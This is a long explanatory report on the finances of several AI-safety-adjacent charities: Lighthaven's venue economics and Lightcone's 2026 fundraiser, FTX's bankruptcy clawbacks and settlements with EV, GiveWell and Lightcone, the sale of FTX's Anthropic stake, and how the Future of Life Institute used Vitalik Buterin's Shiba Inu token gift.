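The venue also lost part of its largest booking in 2026. MATS had hired it for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's revenue, but then moved its summer programme to its own premises. Habryka expected revenue to rise in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, but he did not think Lightcone could replace all the bookings within a year. He forecast that revenue would rise by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026.

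By the middle of 2026 the projection had risen to $3.5 million, although autumn bookings were sparse. The feasibility study concludes that this would cover the interest. By its figures, that requires at least 60 cents of each extra dollar of revenue to be profit, which is plausible for a venue with empty days and mostly fixed costs. But if Lightcone still has to pay property tax, the venue would fall slightly short of covering the interest even if all the extra revenue were profit.

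### Who uses it, and what they pay

Lighthaven has seven buildings and about 30,000 square feet, close to the size of Wytham. About half of this is open to event guests, and the gardens add more room for most of the year. It can hold a conference of about 500 people, and guests can sleep on site. When the venue opened, Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gave a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with discounts for projects Lightcone thought good for the world.

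Outside organisations run nearly all the events at Lighthaven. Lightcone ran two of its own in 2025. LessOnline, a conference for bloggers and their readers, drew more than 600 people and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. For Inkhaven, 41 writers stayed for November and each published a post every day. Lightcone estimates that Inkhaven cost it about $50,000, mainly because it could not hire the venue out to anyone else.

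In one recent year, about $500,000 of Lightcone's donations supported Lighthaven, which hosted more than 35 programmes and large events, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. That is at most about $14,000 of donations each. Wytham's users generally paid nothing, so donors generally covered its running costs, which were £48,000 an event even in its cheaper second year. The comparison leaves out the grants for Lighthaven's renovation and any loss on a future sale, but charging for events has made Lighthaven much less dependent on donors.

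### Evidence that the venue helps

Lightcone's main estimate of Lighthaven's value comes from how it sets prices for organisations it knows well. It asks an organiser how much they would pay before preferring another venue, works out what the event would cost Lightcone, and charges the midpoint. If an event costs Lightcone $20,000 and is worth $40,000 to the organiser, the price is $30,000.

On average, as in this example, organisers put the value at about twice Lightcone's extra cost, which makes it about 1.33 times the price. Lightcone Infrastructure multiplied its projected 2025 event revenue of $3.1 million by that ratio to get $4.12 million. Lighthaven cost $3.6 million, and Lightcone argues that anyone who thinks the organisers are worth funding should think Lighthaven is too, as long as it costs less than $4.12 million.

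The method has the advantages of measuring what organisers would give up, rather than whether they enjoyed themselves, and of giving them a reason to understate the value, since a lower answer means a lower price. But Lightcone assumes that the ratio holds for events whose prices it did not negotiate in this way. The margin also depends on cheap capital. If the $20 million loan and the $3 million of renovation grants both had to earn 7%, the yearly cost would be about $4.2 million, slightly more than the estimated value. And the calculation assumes that the events do good.

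Habryka also guesses that about 1% of the Bay Area's thousand most important conversations in a year took place during Lightcone's events at Lighthaven. This is a much larger claim, and nobody could check it.

Lightcone's appeal also includes other people's opinions, some of them unfavourable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Lighthaven by far the best event venue he has seen and is 70% confident that people will one day talk about it the way they talk about Bell Labs. He discloses that he sits on CFAR's board and has long known everyone involved. At LessOnline, the 360 people who filled in a feedback form rated the venue 9.1 out of 10 on average. This is good evidence that guests like the venue, but very little evidence that it changes what they do afterwards.

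Other judgements are more reserved. Eli Rose, who used to assess Lightcone's grants at Open Philanthropy, thought well of LessWrong but had no strong view on the charity's other projects. One commenter called Lighthaven a moderate success and thought expanding it was very likely to help. Another valued it much more than the rest of Lightcone's work and wished the charity would split so that people could fund the venue alone. A donor who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again, partly because he was unenthusiastic about most conferences.

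A researcher said he met a co-author while visiting Lighthaven, and that a conversation there persuaded them to change the subject of their paper, which he credits with his later success. He conceded that another shared office in Berkeley could have led to the same paper. Lighthaven may well have helped him, but many of the people who meet there live near each other and would have had other chances to meet.

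### The 2026 fundraiser

At the end of 2025 Lightcone had enough money in the bank for less than a month. Few large foundations were able or willing to support it, so it appealed mainly to individuals. It wanted $3 million, needed about $2 million to carry on as before, and estimated that it needed at least $1.4 million to survive. If it raised only $1.4 million, it would borrow against the neighbouring property, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and reduce the venue's income. If it raised less, Habryka expected to close the charity and start selling Lighthaven.

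By June 2026, six months into the year the money was meant to cover, the fundraiser's page on Every.org, a donation platform, showed $1,457,155. This was just above the minimum but still short of $2 million. Every.org was the main public channel for donations, but Lightcone also takes large gifts of cryptocurrency and other assets directly, so it may have raised more.

Lightcone could also charge its clients more. One commenter on an earlier appeal suggested charging regular clients nearly the most they would pay, since they would lose the venue if Lightcone failed. Lightcone estimates that this could bring in up to $1 million more a year, which would more than close the gap. But the higher price would offset most of what those clients gain from the venue, and many of them are non-profits that also depend on donations. A modest increase would still shift some of the cost to the groups that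 value Lighthaven, and away from people who give to Lightcone because they like LessWrong.

### Objections to the loan and the guests

Some critics object that people who give to Lightcone are really paying Tallinn, who keeps a claim on a renovated property if the payments stop. They add that he may take tax deductions for gifts to a charity that pays interest to his own company.

The first part is accurate for 2025, when nearly half of Lightcone's donations went towards interest. But that doesn't mean Tallinn profits. If he gives Lightcone $1 million and his company Slimrock receives $1 million in interest, then apart from tax he is in the same position as if he had lent the money without interest. Whether he gains on tax depends on where he pays it and how Slimrock's interest is taxed. He has also accepted late payment and bears most of the risk that the property will lose value.

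Other donors have a better reason to complain, because their gifts help pay interest to someone far richer than they are, who could easily afford to lower the rate. One argument for charging interest is that it makes Lightcone set prices that reflect the building's cost, which Wytham never had to do. This argument supports charging the venue's clients, but it is much weaker when their payments don't cover the interest and readers of a forum have to make up the shortfall.

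In June 2024 the Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to people linked to scientific racism. Although outside organisers run most events and choose the speakers, Lightcone decides which clients to accept and offers discounts to those it favours, so it has more responsibility for them than an ordinary hotel would.

Samin (2025), in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, objected that Habryka was willing to let AI companies hold events at Lighthaven to recruit people who would make AI more capable. Samin was staying at the venue for Inkhaven when he published this. Habryka replied that the claim was technically true, but that he would add a large "tax", perhaps charging three or four times the usual price or more. He argued that at a high enough price, the companies would almost certainly lose more than they gained.

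One weakness of that argument is that a company that agrees to pay four times the normal price presumably expects the event to be worth at least that much to it. A stronger argument would be that Lightcone could achieve more with the money than the company could with a few extra recruits, especially since a rich company could easily hire another venue. The dispute was about what Habryka would be willing to do, and Samin did not show that such an event had taken place. Habryka also wants to limit how much of Lightcone's funding comes from employees of the leading AI companies, probably to about 40%, because he fears they could jointly put pressure on it.

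### Whether it was a good purchase

Around the end of 2024, Habryka compared Lighthaven with the rented offices it had replaced. Lightcone had spent about $3 million of grants on the building and lost about $1.5 million running it. Keeping the offices would have cost about $2 million over the same period. If the two were equally useful, the purchase had left Lightcone about $2.5 million worse off, not counting any rise in property prices.

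In 2025 Lighthaven began to make up its earlier extra costs. It needed only $400,000 from donors, not counting the interest left over from 2024, while the offices would have cost roughly $1 million a year. At that rate it would take about three more years to recover the rest. But Habryka had valued the property at $20 million, the full amount of the loan. If it sold for $15 million, the project as a whole would be another $5 million worse off, and Tallinn would bear that loss.

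Habryka guessed that buying the hotel made sense in hindsight, even without FTX. He also thought that nobody would have risked funding it without the confidence FTX had created, and that it could easily have turned out much worse. Unlike Wytham, Lighthaven stayed open when money became scarce, because its clients were paying most of the bills and its lender was willing to wait.

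## FTX: donations that had to be given back

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, charities it had funded lost the grants they were expecting, and the people winding up the company wanted back much of what it had already given. Effective Ventures (EV) repaid $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure had already spent nearly all its FTX money and settled for $1.7 million after FTX's estate sued.

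### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's business, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan ran it. They planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in the first year. A fund spending anywhere near $1 billion would have dominated the field, since even in 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety.

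Besides making its own grants, the fund authorised other people, called regrantors, to award its money on their own initiative. FTX supervised them lightly. Regrantors could decide quickly and back people a central staff would never have met. One of these grants paid for someone's memoirs. But the scheme spread FTX's money among small recipients who were unlikely to have reserves or lawyers if anyone asked for it back.

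FTX's larger gifts included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which raises money from other donors; $10 million for the vaccine developer HelixNano; and $5 million for Ought, which builds AI tools to help people reason. The EA Forum page puts the Future Fund's total grants at around $100 million, while The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* gives $132 million, citing Reuters. By either figure, the fund had given only slightly more than its planned minimum when the money ran out.

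The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy and warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some university researchers never received money they were counting on, while others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to, according to ABI (2023), the news service of the American Bankruptcy Institute. Organisations had also hired staff and signed contracts because they expected FTX to keep giving. For example, FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Lightcone's annual spending later fell from $8 million to $3 million.

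### How a bankrupt company's estate recovers a gift

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, its property becomes an estate, and whoever manages the estate can undo some of the company's earlier payments. Lawyers call these payments fraudulent transfers, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A claim for a gift works as follows:

1. The estate's managers look for payments the company made before it filed. Federal law lets them go back two years, and they can also use state laws, which typically go back four.
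2. They show either that the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got less than reasonably equivalent value for its money. Insolvency and poor value are enough without any bad intent.
3. The recipient can keep the money to the extent that it acted in good faith and gave the company something of value in return. It has to show both.
4. If it cannot, the court can order it to hand back the money or pay the same amount from other funds.

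Suppose a company gives a charity $1 million in July and goes bankrupt in November, by which time the charity has spent $800,000 on research. The estate can claim the whole $1 million, because the company's creditors got nothing in return, however good the research was. If the company had spent the money on rent instead, the landlord could normally have kept it, because the company would have had the use of an office.

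In 1998, Congress gave charities some protection against losing gifts when a donor goes bankrupt. If a person donates no more than 15% of their gross income in a year, the bankruptcy estate cannot recover the gift merely because the donor was insolvent and got nothing in return. This did not help FTX's grantees, for two reasons raised in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion between a commenter and Habryka, the head of Lightcone. The rule covers gifts by people, not companies, and it does not apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

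A charity may have passed the money on before the estate claims it. A later recipient can keep it if they gave value for it in good faith and without knowing that the original payment could be challenged. A salaried researcher has given work in return, but an organisation that received the money as a gift has a harder case for keeping it.

### The settlements with Effective Ventures and GiveWell

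EV consisted of two charities, one British and one American, which settled separately in 2023. The American charity agreed to pay $22.54 million and the British one $4,246,503. The total, $26,786,503, is the full amount they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

The estate also agreed to give up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter replying to Habryka said the estate might have lost that part of the case because most of the money had arrived in 2018, more than four years before the bankruptcy, and it was much less clear that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, was insolvent then. The commenter thought EV had most likely settled because it had no workable defence for the 2022 gifts. EV may also have wanted to avoid the publicity of a trial, but its weak legal position is enough to explain why it paid in full.

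EV paid with money from FTX or money that other donors had agreed it could use this way. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the American settlement. FTX had intended most of that money for Longview and the team that runs the movement's conferences, with $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship and about $750,000 each for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. EV promised that none of its projects would have to find extra money.

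When EV announced the settlements, it also said it would spin off its projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, as independent organisations over the next year or two. Fiscal sponsorship had let the projects start quickly, but EV legally owned them all, so a claim over one project's grant was a claim against the whole charity.

GiveWell, the charity evaluator, received $1.5 million in FTX money through the New Venture Fund and sent it to its recommended charities in May 2022. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, and in return the estate gave up any claim against the charities that had received the money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, also settled and returned FTX funds.

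Small recipients were partly protected by the cost of suing them. When the estate asked the court to approve EV's settlement, it said that suing many of the people and groups EV had funded with FTX's money would cost more than it was worth. The estate's senior lawyers reportedly charged about $2,000 an hour, so 25 hours of their time would have cost as much as a $50,000 grant.

### The Charity Commission's findings on EV

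EV's British trustees reported FTX's collapse to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, which opened a formal inquiry a month later. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) praises how the trustees handled the crisis. They set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money the charity still held. They also asked for and received a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects people who have to deal with money they suspect is criminal.

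The Commission was more critical of how EV had run itself beforehand. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, and it was not always clear which organisation they were acting for. EV had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed, and had given them no formal training on such conflicts. Staff had not followed or regularly reviewed EV's financial policies as its income grew. EV had no dedicated finance team until 2022, the year it bought Wytham Abbey.

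The Commission found no evidence that the two trustees had acted against EV's interests or that EV had mismanaged a conflict over FTX money. Both resigned during the inquiry. The trustees also reported a safeguarding incident involving a board member, which had happened before that person joined the board. Their investigation found no wider pattern. The Commission gave EV formal advice in January 2024 and closed the inquiry that May without imposing a penalty.

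In 2022, EV's board included people connected to two major donors, FTX and Open Philanthropy. Two trustees had links to FTX, and Claire Zabel worked at Open Philanthropy when it paid for the abbey. They may have behaved properly throughout, but EV had no reliable procedure for checking.

### The claim against Lightcone

On 13 May 2024 the estate sued Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). CFAR was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor in 2022, so it was the legal recipient of the grants. The other defendants were the FTX Foundation, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. (a new corporation into which Habryka had so far put $50), and the company that bought the Berkeley hotel.

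The estate sought $4.9 million, which Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) breaks down into a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers totalling $2.9 million. The later transfers must include the $1 million deposit on the hotel, which leaves $3.9 million in grants. Habryka put the grants at about $4 million.

FTX had sent the deposit in two payments of $500,000, in July and August 2022, to a title company, which holds a buyer's money until a property sale is complete. The deposit was a loan, and FTX was to get it back once Lightcone had its financing. The sale went through on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy, and the estate found no record of a repayment. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned the money and that the title company still had it. He said that the title company had tried to return it, but that everyone he knew at FTX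 had left and nobody answered at the address the company had for FTX.

Habryka also denied that any FTX money was used to buy the hotel. The estate alleged that a large part of a $1.5 million general grant in October was used for the purchase, but it stated this as a belief and did not claim that its records proved it. Tallinn's loan covered the whole price, which supports Habryka. However, a general grant that pays salaries can free other money for builders, so FTX may well have helped the project indirectly. The dispute made little difference to the estate's main claim, because the estate could demand the grants back however Lightcone had spent them.

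Habryka said that Lightcone had spent almost all the grant money on its offices and websites by the time FTX collapsed, and had run out of money by early 2023. He asked Open Philanthropy for funds to repay FTX's creditors, but it declined. He left some of the FTX estate's letters unanswered for months while he interviewed bankruptcy lawyers, all of whom advised him to wait. He later thought this advice had probably been a mistake.

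Before the suit, Lightcone offered about $700,000, or 17.5 cents per dollar of grants. Habryka said the estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer. By the end of 2024 the two sides had settled for $1.7 million, according to Lightcone's fundraising appeal *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Tallinn's advance covered all of it. The table compares this settlement with the others, assuming that the New Venture Fund paid as much as GiveWell did.

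| Recipient | Received from FTX | Repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV (US), 2018 to 2022 | $25.24 million | $22.54 million | 89% |
| EV (UK), 2022 | $4.25 million | $4.25 million | 100% |
| New Venture Fund and GiveWell | $1.5 million | $1.25 million | 83% |
| Lightcone and CFAR, without the deposit | $3.9 million | $1.7 million | 44% |

Lightcone probably got better terms because the estate would have struggled to collect more. Having already spent the money was not a legal defence, but Lightcone had almost no cash, and Tallinn's company had first claim on the hotel. Legal fees of about $600,000, another 15% of what FTX had given Lightcone, brought its total cost to nearly 60% of the grants. Habryka also put most of his energy into the case for a year. The estate got $1 million more than Lightcone had first offered, enough to pay for 500 hours of a senior lawyer's time.

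### FTX's Anthropic shares

The estate made far more by selling one of FTX's investments than it recovered from FTX's grantees. FTX had paid $500 million in 2021 for shares in Anthropic, and still held about 7.8% of the company when a judge approved their sale in early 2024, according to ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic*. The estate first sold 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought more than half of them, The Block reported. About two months later, the estate sold the other 15 million for $452 million, according to Patrick's *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

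The total was about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. EV, Lightcone, GiveWell and the Alignment Research Center, another grantee, together returned about $30 million, roughly 2% of that. The rise in the value of Anthropic and of cryptocurrencies had already made it less urgent to recover money from others. Early in 2024 the estate gave up a claim for at least $323.5 million against the former owners of FTX's European business, who agreed to buy the business back for $32.7 million. The estate nevertheless sued Lightcone that May. In July 2025 it agreed to dismiss six suits over $28.75 million in political donations (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*).

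The buyers of the estate's Anthropic shares stood to gain about $35 billion when the company went public in November 2026, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. That is about 26 times what the estate received. But the estate had good reason to sell, because customers' claims were fixed in dollars. If it had kept the shares, customers would have borne much of the risk of a fall in price without a right to most of the gain.

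### Whether recipients owed the money back morally

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on making AI systems safe, decided to return its $1.25 million grant before it knew whether it had to. ARC explained in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and sent it to the estate in 2024, less expenses. The news organisation ProPublica (2022) made a similar decision about $1.6 million from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. Stanford University promised in 2023 to return all of its FTX gifts, worth millions of dollars (Pollard and Randles, 2023).

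The basic argument for repayment is that the money belonged to FTX's customers, so FTX had no right to give it away, however good the recipients' intentions. The commenter who discussed the law with Habryka added that charities had at least done some good with the grants, while the victims had got nothing from them.

ARC recognised that its own choice was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace it. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had spent the money, especially on projects they would never have started without FTX. Those organisations could repay only with donations that other people had given to support research. EV and Lightcone could ask rich supporters to help, but a small charity might have had to close. It makes sense to accept partial repayment from a charity that cannot afford more, but these difficulties give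 a charity with money in the bank only a weak reason to pay nothing.

Others questioned how much of the money was tainted. FTX also had honest income, and one forum participant suggested that recipients owed back only what they received after the company began to wrong its depositors. On that view, EV could reasonably keep the gifts from 2018 and 2019. The argument is a much weaker defense of keeping gifts from 2022, when FTX was already failing its customers.

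Some people also doubted that repayments would reach the victims, fearing at first that the FTX Foundation would keep any refund. The settlements paid the estate instead, but by then customers no longer seemed to need the money. In January 2024 a lawyer for FTX told the court that the company expected to repay customers in full, and a judge approved the plan that October. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024) adds that even FTX's shareholders might receive something. The forum participant thought a charity could ethically keep money that would otherwise go to shareholders, because shareholders had accepted the risk of bad management.

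In 2022 ARC had reserved the right to change its mind if creditors were unexpectedly made whole, yet it still returned the grant. One reason to return it is that "in full" meant the dollar value of customers' holdings in November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were very low. Two years later, the payment for a bitcoin holding bought back far less bitcoin than the customer had held. John J. Ray III, who ran FTX after its collapse, also rejected the idea that repayment showed the company had been sound, according to CNN's *FTX customers are getting a rare good deal* (2024). He told the court that Bankman-Fried had left it "neither solvent nor safe". Even so, the moral case for returning a grant was weaker in late 2024 than in 2022, when nobody could count on customers getting their money back.

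Habryka thought the law itself was unfair to charities and wanted Congress to extend the 1998 protection to gifts from companies and foundations. The commenter replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, since the protection does not cover intentional fraud. Shortening the period an estate can look back over would have helped only if Congress cut it to a few months, because Lightcone received its first FTX grant about eight months before the bankruptcy. With a period that short, the owners of a failing company could give its money to causes they liked instead of paying its debts.

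The commenter was more open to protecting large gifts if they came from companies that had passed a thorough audit. Otherwise, he preferred warning charities about the risk to insuring them at the creditors' expense. A cautious charity could hold a large gift from an unaudited company for two to four years before spending it, but that would defeat the purpose of a fund like FTX's, which wanted its grantees to grow quickly.

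## Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens and the Future of Life Institute

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a large quantity of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. FLI is a small charity that works on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It became widely known in 2023 for an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI research. FLI recorded the gift at $665.8 million in its accounts. Buterin expected it to raise $10 million to $25 million from the tokens, but it raised about $500 million.

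The tokens belonged to Buterin, whereas FTX gave away money that its customers had a claim to. The dispute over his gift is about how FLI has used the proceeds.

### How Buterin came to own half the supply

An anonymous developer called Ryoshi created SHIB in August 2020 and sent half of the tokens to Buterin, who had not asked for them. Ryoshi hoped that Buterin's name would attract buyers and that he would never sell. Ryoshi wrote that SHIB would survive as long as Buterin did not "rug us", crypto slang for an insider selling out at other holders' expense (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*).

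By the spring of 2021 the tokens were worth billions of dollars on paper. Buterin expected the bubble to burst and wanted to get rid of them first. He kept the access key offline in two parts. To combine them, he called his stepmother in Canada and had her read out a 78-digit number from his closet, which he added to another number in his backpack, according to Malwa (2026) in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. A forum post, *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, says members of the effective altruism movement urged him to cash out and give, but its writer had no connection with the people involved.

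Buterin recalls splitting the rest equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India, but he leaves out the tokens he destroyed. DL News' *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze* reports that CryptoRelief received about 5% of the total supply and that Buterin "burned" about 40% by sending the tokens to an address nobody can use. He had started with 50%, so about 5% was left for FLI, which is consistent with the equal split he remembers.

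The price of SHIB fell 33% after news of the CryptoRelief gift. Two other joke tokens that Buterin gave away fell further, Akita Inu by 44% and Dogelon Mars by 57%. Ether also lost 10% in a day, so a wider fall in the market probably explains part of the drop. CryptoRelief was still working out how to sell its tokens, so traders were reacting mainly to expected sales.

### Why the quoted value was too high

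The quoted value of a holding is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, but that price shows only what the next small sale would fetch. According to DL News, Buterin told a podcast in June 2021 that selling even $1 million of the tokens would make the price collapse.

A simple trading pool shows why. On some exchanges, people trade with an automated pool that holds both tokens and dollars. The pool sets its price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same after every trade. If it holds X tokens and Y dollars, someone who sells q tokens receives

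cash = Y × q / (X + q)

Suppose the pool holds 100 million tokens and $10 million, so the price is 10 cents. A charity owns another 100 million tokens, with a quoted value of $10 million. After the charity sells them all, the pool holds 200 million tokens. The product of the pool's tokens and dollars must stay constant, so the pool keeps $5 million and the charity receives the other $5 million. The table shows the result for three sizes of sale, ignoring fees.

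| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Cash received | Share of quoted value | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1 million | $0.91 million | 91% | 8.3 cents |
| 100 million | $10 million | $5 million | 50% | 2.5 cents |
| 400 million | $40 million | $8 million | 20% | 0.4 cents |

However many tokens the charity sells at once, it can never get more than the $10 million in the pool.

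The charity can raise more by waiting for new buyers between sales. If it sells 25 million tokens, it receives $2 million and the price falls to 6.4 cents. If buyers then push the price back to 10 cents before each of three more sales of the same size, the charity raises $8 million in all. If no buyers come, selling in four parts raises the same $5 million as selling everything at once. Waiting therefore raises more only if other people still want the token, and the price could collapse in the meantime.

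### What the two charities raised

Wintermute, a British trading firm, offered to sell CryptoRelief's tokens at cost. It sold them in several batches on conventional and automated exchanges. Its chief executive, Evgeny Gaevoy, thought it could recover about half of their paper value at best. The sale raised $463.9 million, or 45% of the $1.02 billion quoted when Buterin made the gift.

That money was separate from the $500 million FLI raised. FLI's tax filings, in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, support Buterin's figure. Its net assets rose from $2.4 million to $537.1 million during 2021. Together the two charities raised nearly $1 billion from the tokens. Wintermute's transfer receipt covers only CryptoRelief's sale, and FLI's published figures give the result of its own sale but not who sold the tokens or how.

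FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales that year. If all of this came from SHIB, the tokens raised about $542 million, or 81% of their booked value. Buterin's rounder figure implies 75%. Both percentages are far higher than CryptoRelief's, but they don't show that FLI sold more skilfully. If the two gifts contained the same number of tokens, the two organisations raised similar amounts per token, and FLI had booked each token at about a third less than the price quoted for CryptoRelief's gift.

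Buterin underestimated FLI's proceeds by a factor of at least 20. He was right that the market could not absorb the tokens quickly, but the sales took place during a crypto boom, when new buyers kept arriving. A charity that receives a similar gift cannot count on a boom. If the price had collapsed within days, as Buterin expected, his estimate might have been about right.

The buyers of SHIB supplied the money. One investor complained in CryptoRelief's chat group that ordinary people were watching their life savings melt away. Holders had some warning, since Ryoshi had said openly that the coin's survival depended on Buterin not selling. Buterin also burned about 40% of the supply, which removed a much larger threat to the price than the two charities' sales. The Swedish trader Eric Wall worried instead that the gift had made a worthless coin look respectable, so that more people would put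 money into it.

### Where FLI's money went

FLI held most of the proceeds for less than two years. The table combines figures from its tax filings and later accounts, in millions of dollars, and leaves out small amounts of interest and other income.

| Year | Donations received | Investment gains or losses | Grants made | Other spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | −123.6 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 537.1 |
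| 2022 | 0.02 | −150.8 | 372.7 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 19.5 | 4.3 |

The first large outflow was an investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. The loss was 28% of what the charity had at the start of the year and six times the most Buterin had expected the whole gift to raise. At the end of 2021, only $78 million of FLI's money was in cash and savings. Another $335 million was in securities not publicly traded, and $124 million was in "other assets", according to Intellispect, a database of charity tax returns. A charity that converts a volatile token is still exposed to losses if it puts most of the money into other assets that can fall in value.

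The second outflow was $372.7 million in grants in 2022, but most of the money probably stayed in funds that supported FLI. FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Politico that FLI had moved the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift to a donor-advised fund and to other non-profits that mainly manage assets (Bordelon, 2024, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*). Cumming called this routine for charities with large resources. FLI had already given $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021 for charitable work in support of FLI's own mission.

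Another likely recipient is the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI set up to start three to five new organisations a year. The foundation received $25 million in contributions in 2022, according to Cause IQ, another charity database.

Money has since come back to FLI as needed. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* record gifts of investments worth $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024. In 2025, FLI received $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity that is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the owner of Lighthaven. FLI's *Financial Statements* for that year report that one donor, which must have been this foundation, supplied 99% of its revenue.

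According to the same accounts, FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025 and had total assets of $5.68 million at the end of the year, enough for about six weeks at that rate. The balance sheet understates the money available to FLI, which also draws on what its website calls "funds functioning as an endowment", held by other organisations.

FLI gave away $372.7 million in 2022 and received about $70 million back over the next three years. If nearly all of the 2022 grants went to organisations that hold money for FLI, and those organisations have earned nothing and made no other grants, they would have about $300 million left, enough for between six and seven years of spending at the 2025 rate. The true figure could be much higher or lower than this estimate, because investment returns since 2022 may have been large and the related organisations also run their own programmes.

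The same few people oversee much of this network. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on the boards of seven related non-profits, including the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation. In 2025, FLI paid one of its five board members $470,826 as an employee and a second member $333,185 in consulting fees. These arrangements are legal and FLI discloses them, but they leave few outsiders in a position to question how it uses the gift.

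### Grants and advocacy

FLI has also funded work outside AI. Kindora, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists $619,861 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war and $1.1 million to launch Wise Ancestors, a platform for conserving biodiversity. The Improve the News Foundation received $3.25 million for "improved truth-finding tools" and another $2.95 million for similar work. These grants all fit the broad programme FLI had offered Buterin.

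However, FLI's spending on marketing and communications grew from $1.0 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. Grants were still its largest expense in 2025, at 58% of the total, though some grants also pay for advocacy. In 2021, for example, FLI gave The Future Society $120,000 to campaign on the European Union's AI Act.

FLI's direct lobbying has been modest by comparison. It spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress about AI safety in 2023, and Cumming said its charitable status limited it to $1 million a year. Its lobbyists still helped get rules on general-purpose AI models into the EU's AI Act, and by March 2024 four groups that had received FLI money were advising the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

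### Buterin's objection

In a post on X on 13 March 2026, Buterin explained how FLI had got the money and why he disagreed with its direction. He said FLI had shown him a plan in 2021 that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, and work to promote peace and help people find out what is true, but had since made cultural and political campaigning its main method. He said he had raised his concerns with FLI several times before making them public.

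He worried that political campaigns with large budgets can produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends this. His example was preventing engineered pandemics, where he thought FLI relied mainly on building safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they would refuse dangerous requests. People can get round such safeguards, for instance by retraining a model. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes him as saying that this approach could lead first to a ban on open-source AI, whose weights anyone can download and alter, and then to support for one trusted company that keeps everyone else behind. He also argued that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from rules on dangerous technology, although leaks from government laboratories are among the risks.

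Buterin prefers what he calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means developing protective technologies, such as air filtration, early pandemic detection and hard-to-hack computer hardware, and letting everyone use them. He had recently set aside about $40 million for such work, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026), nearly as much as FLI spent in 2025.

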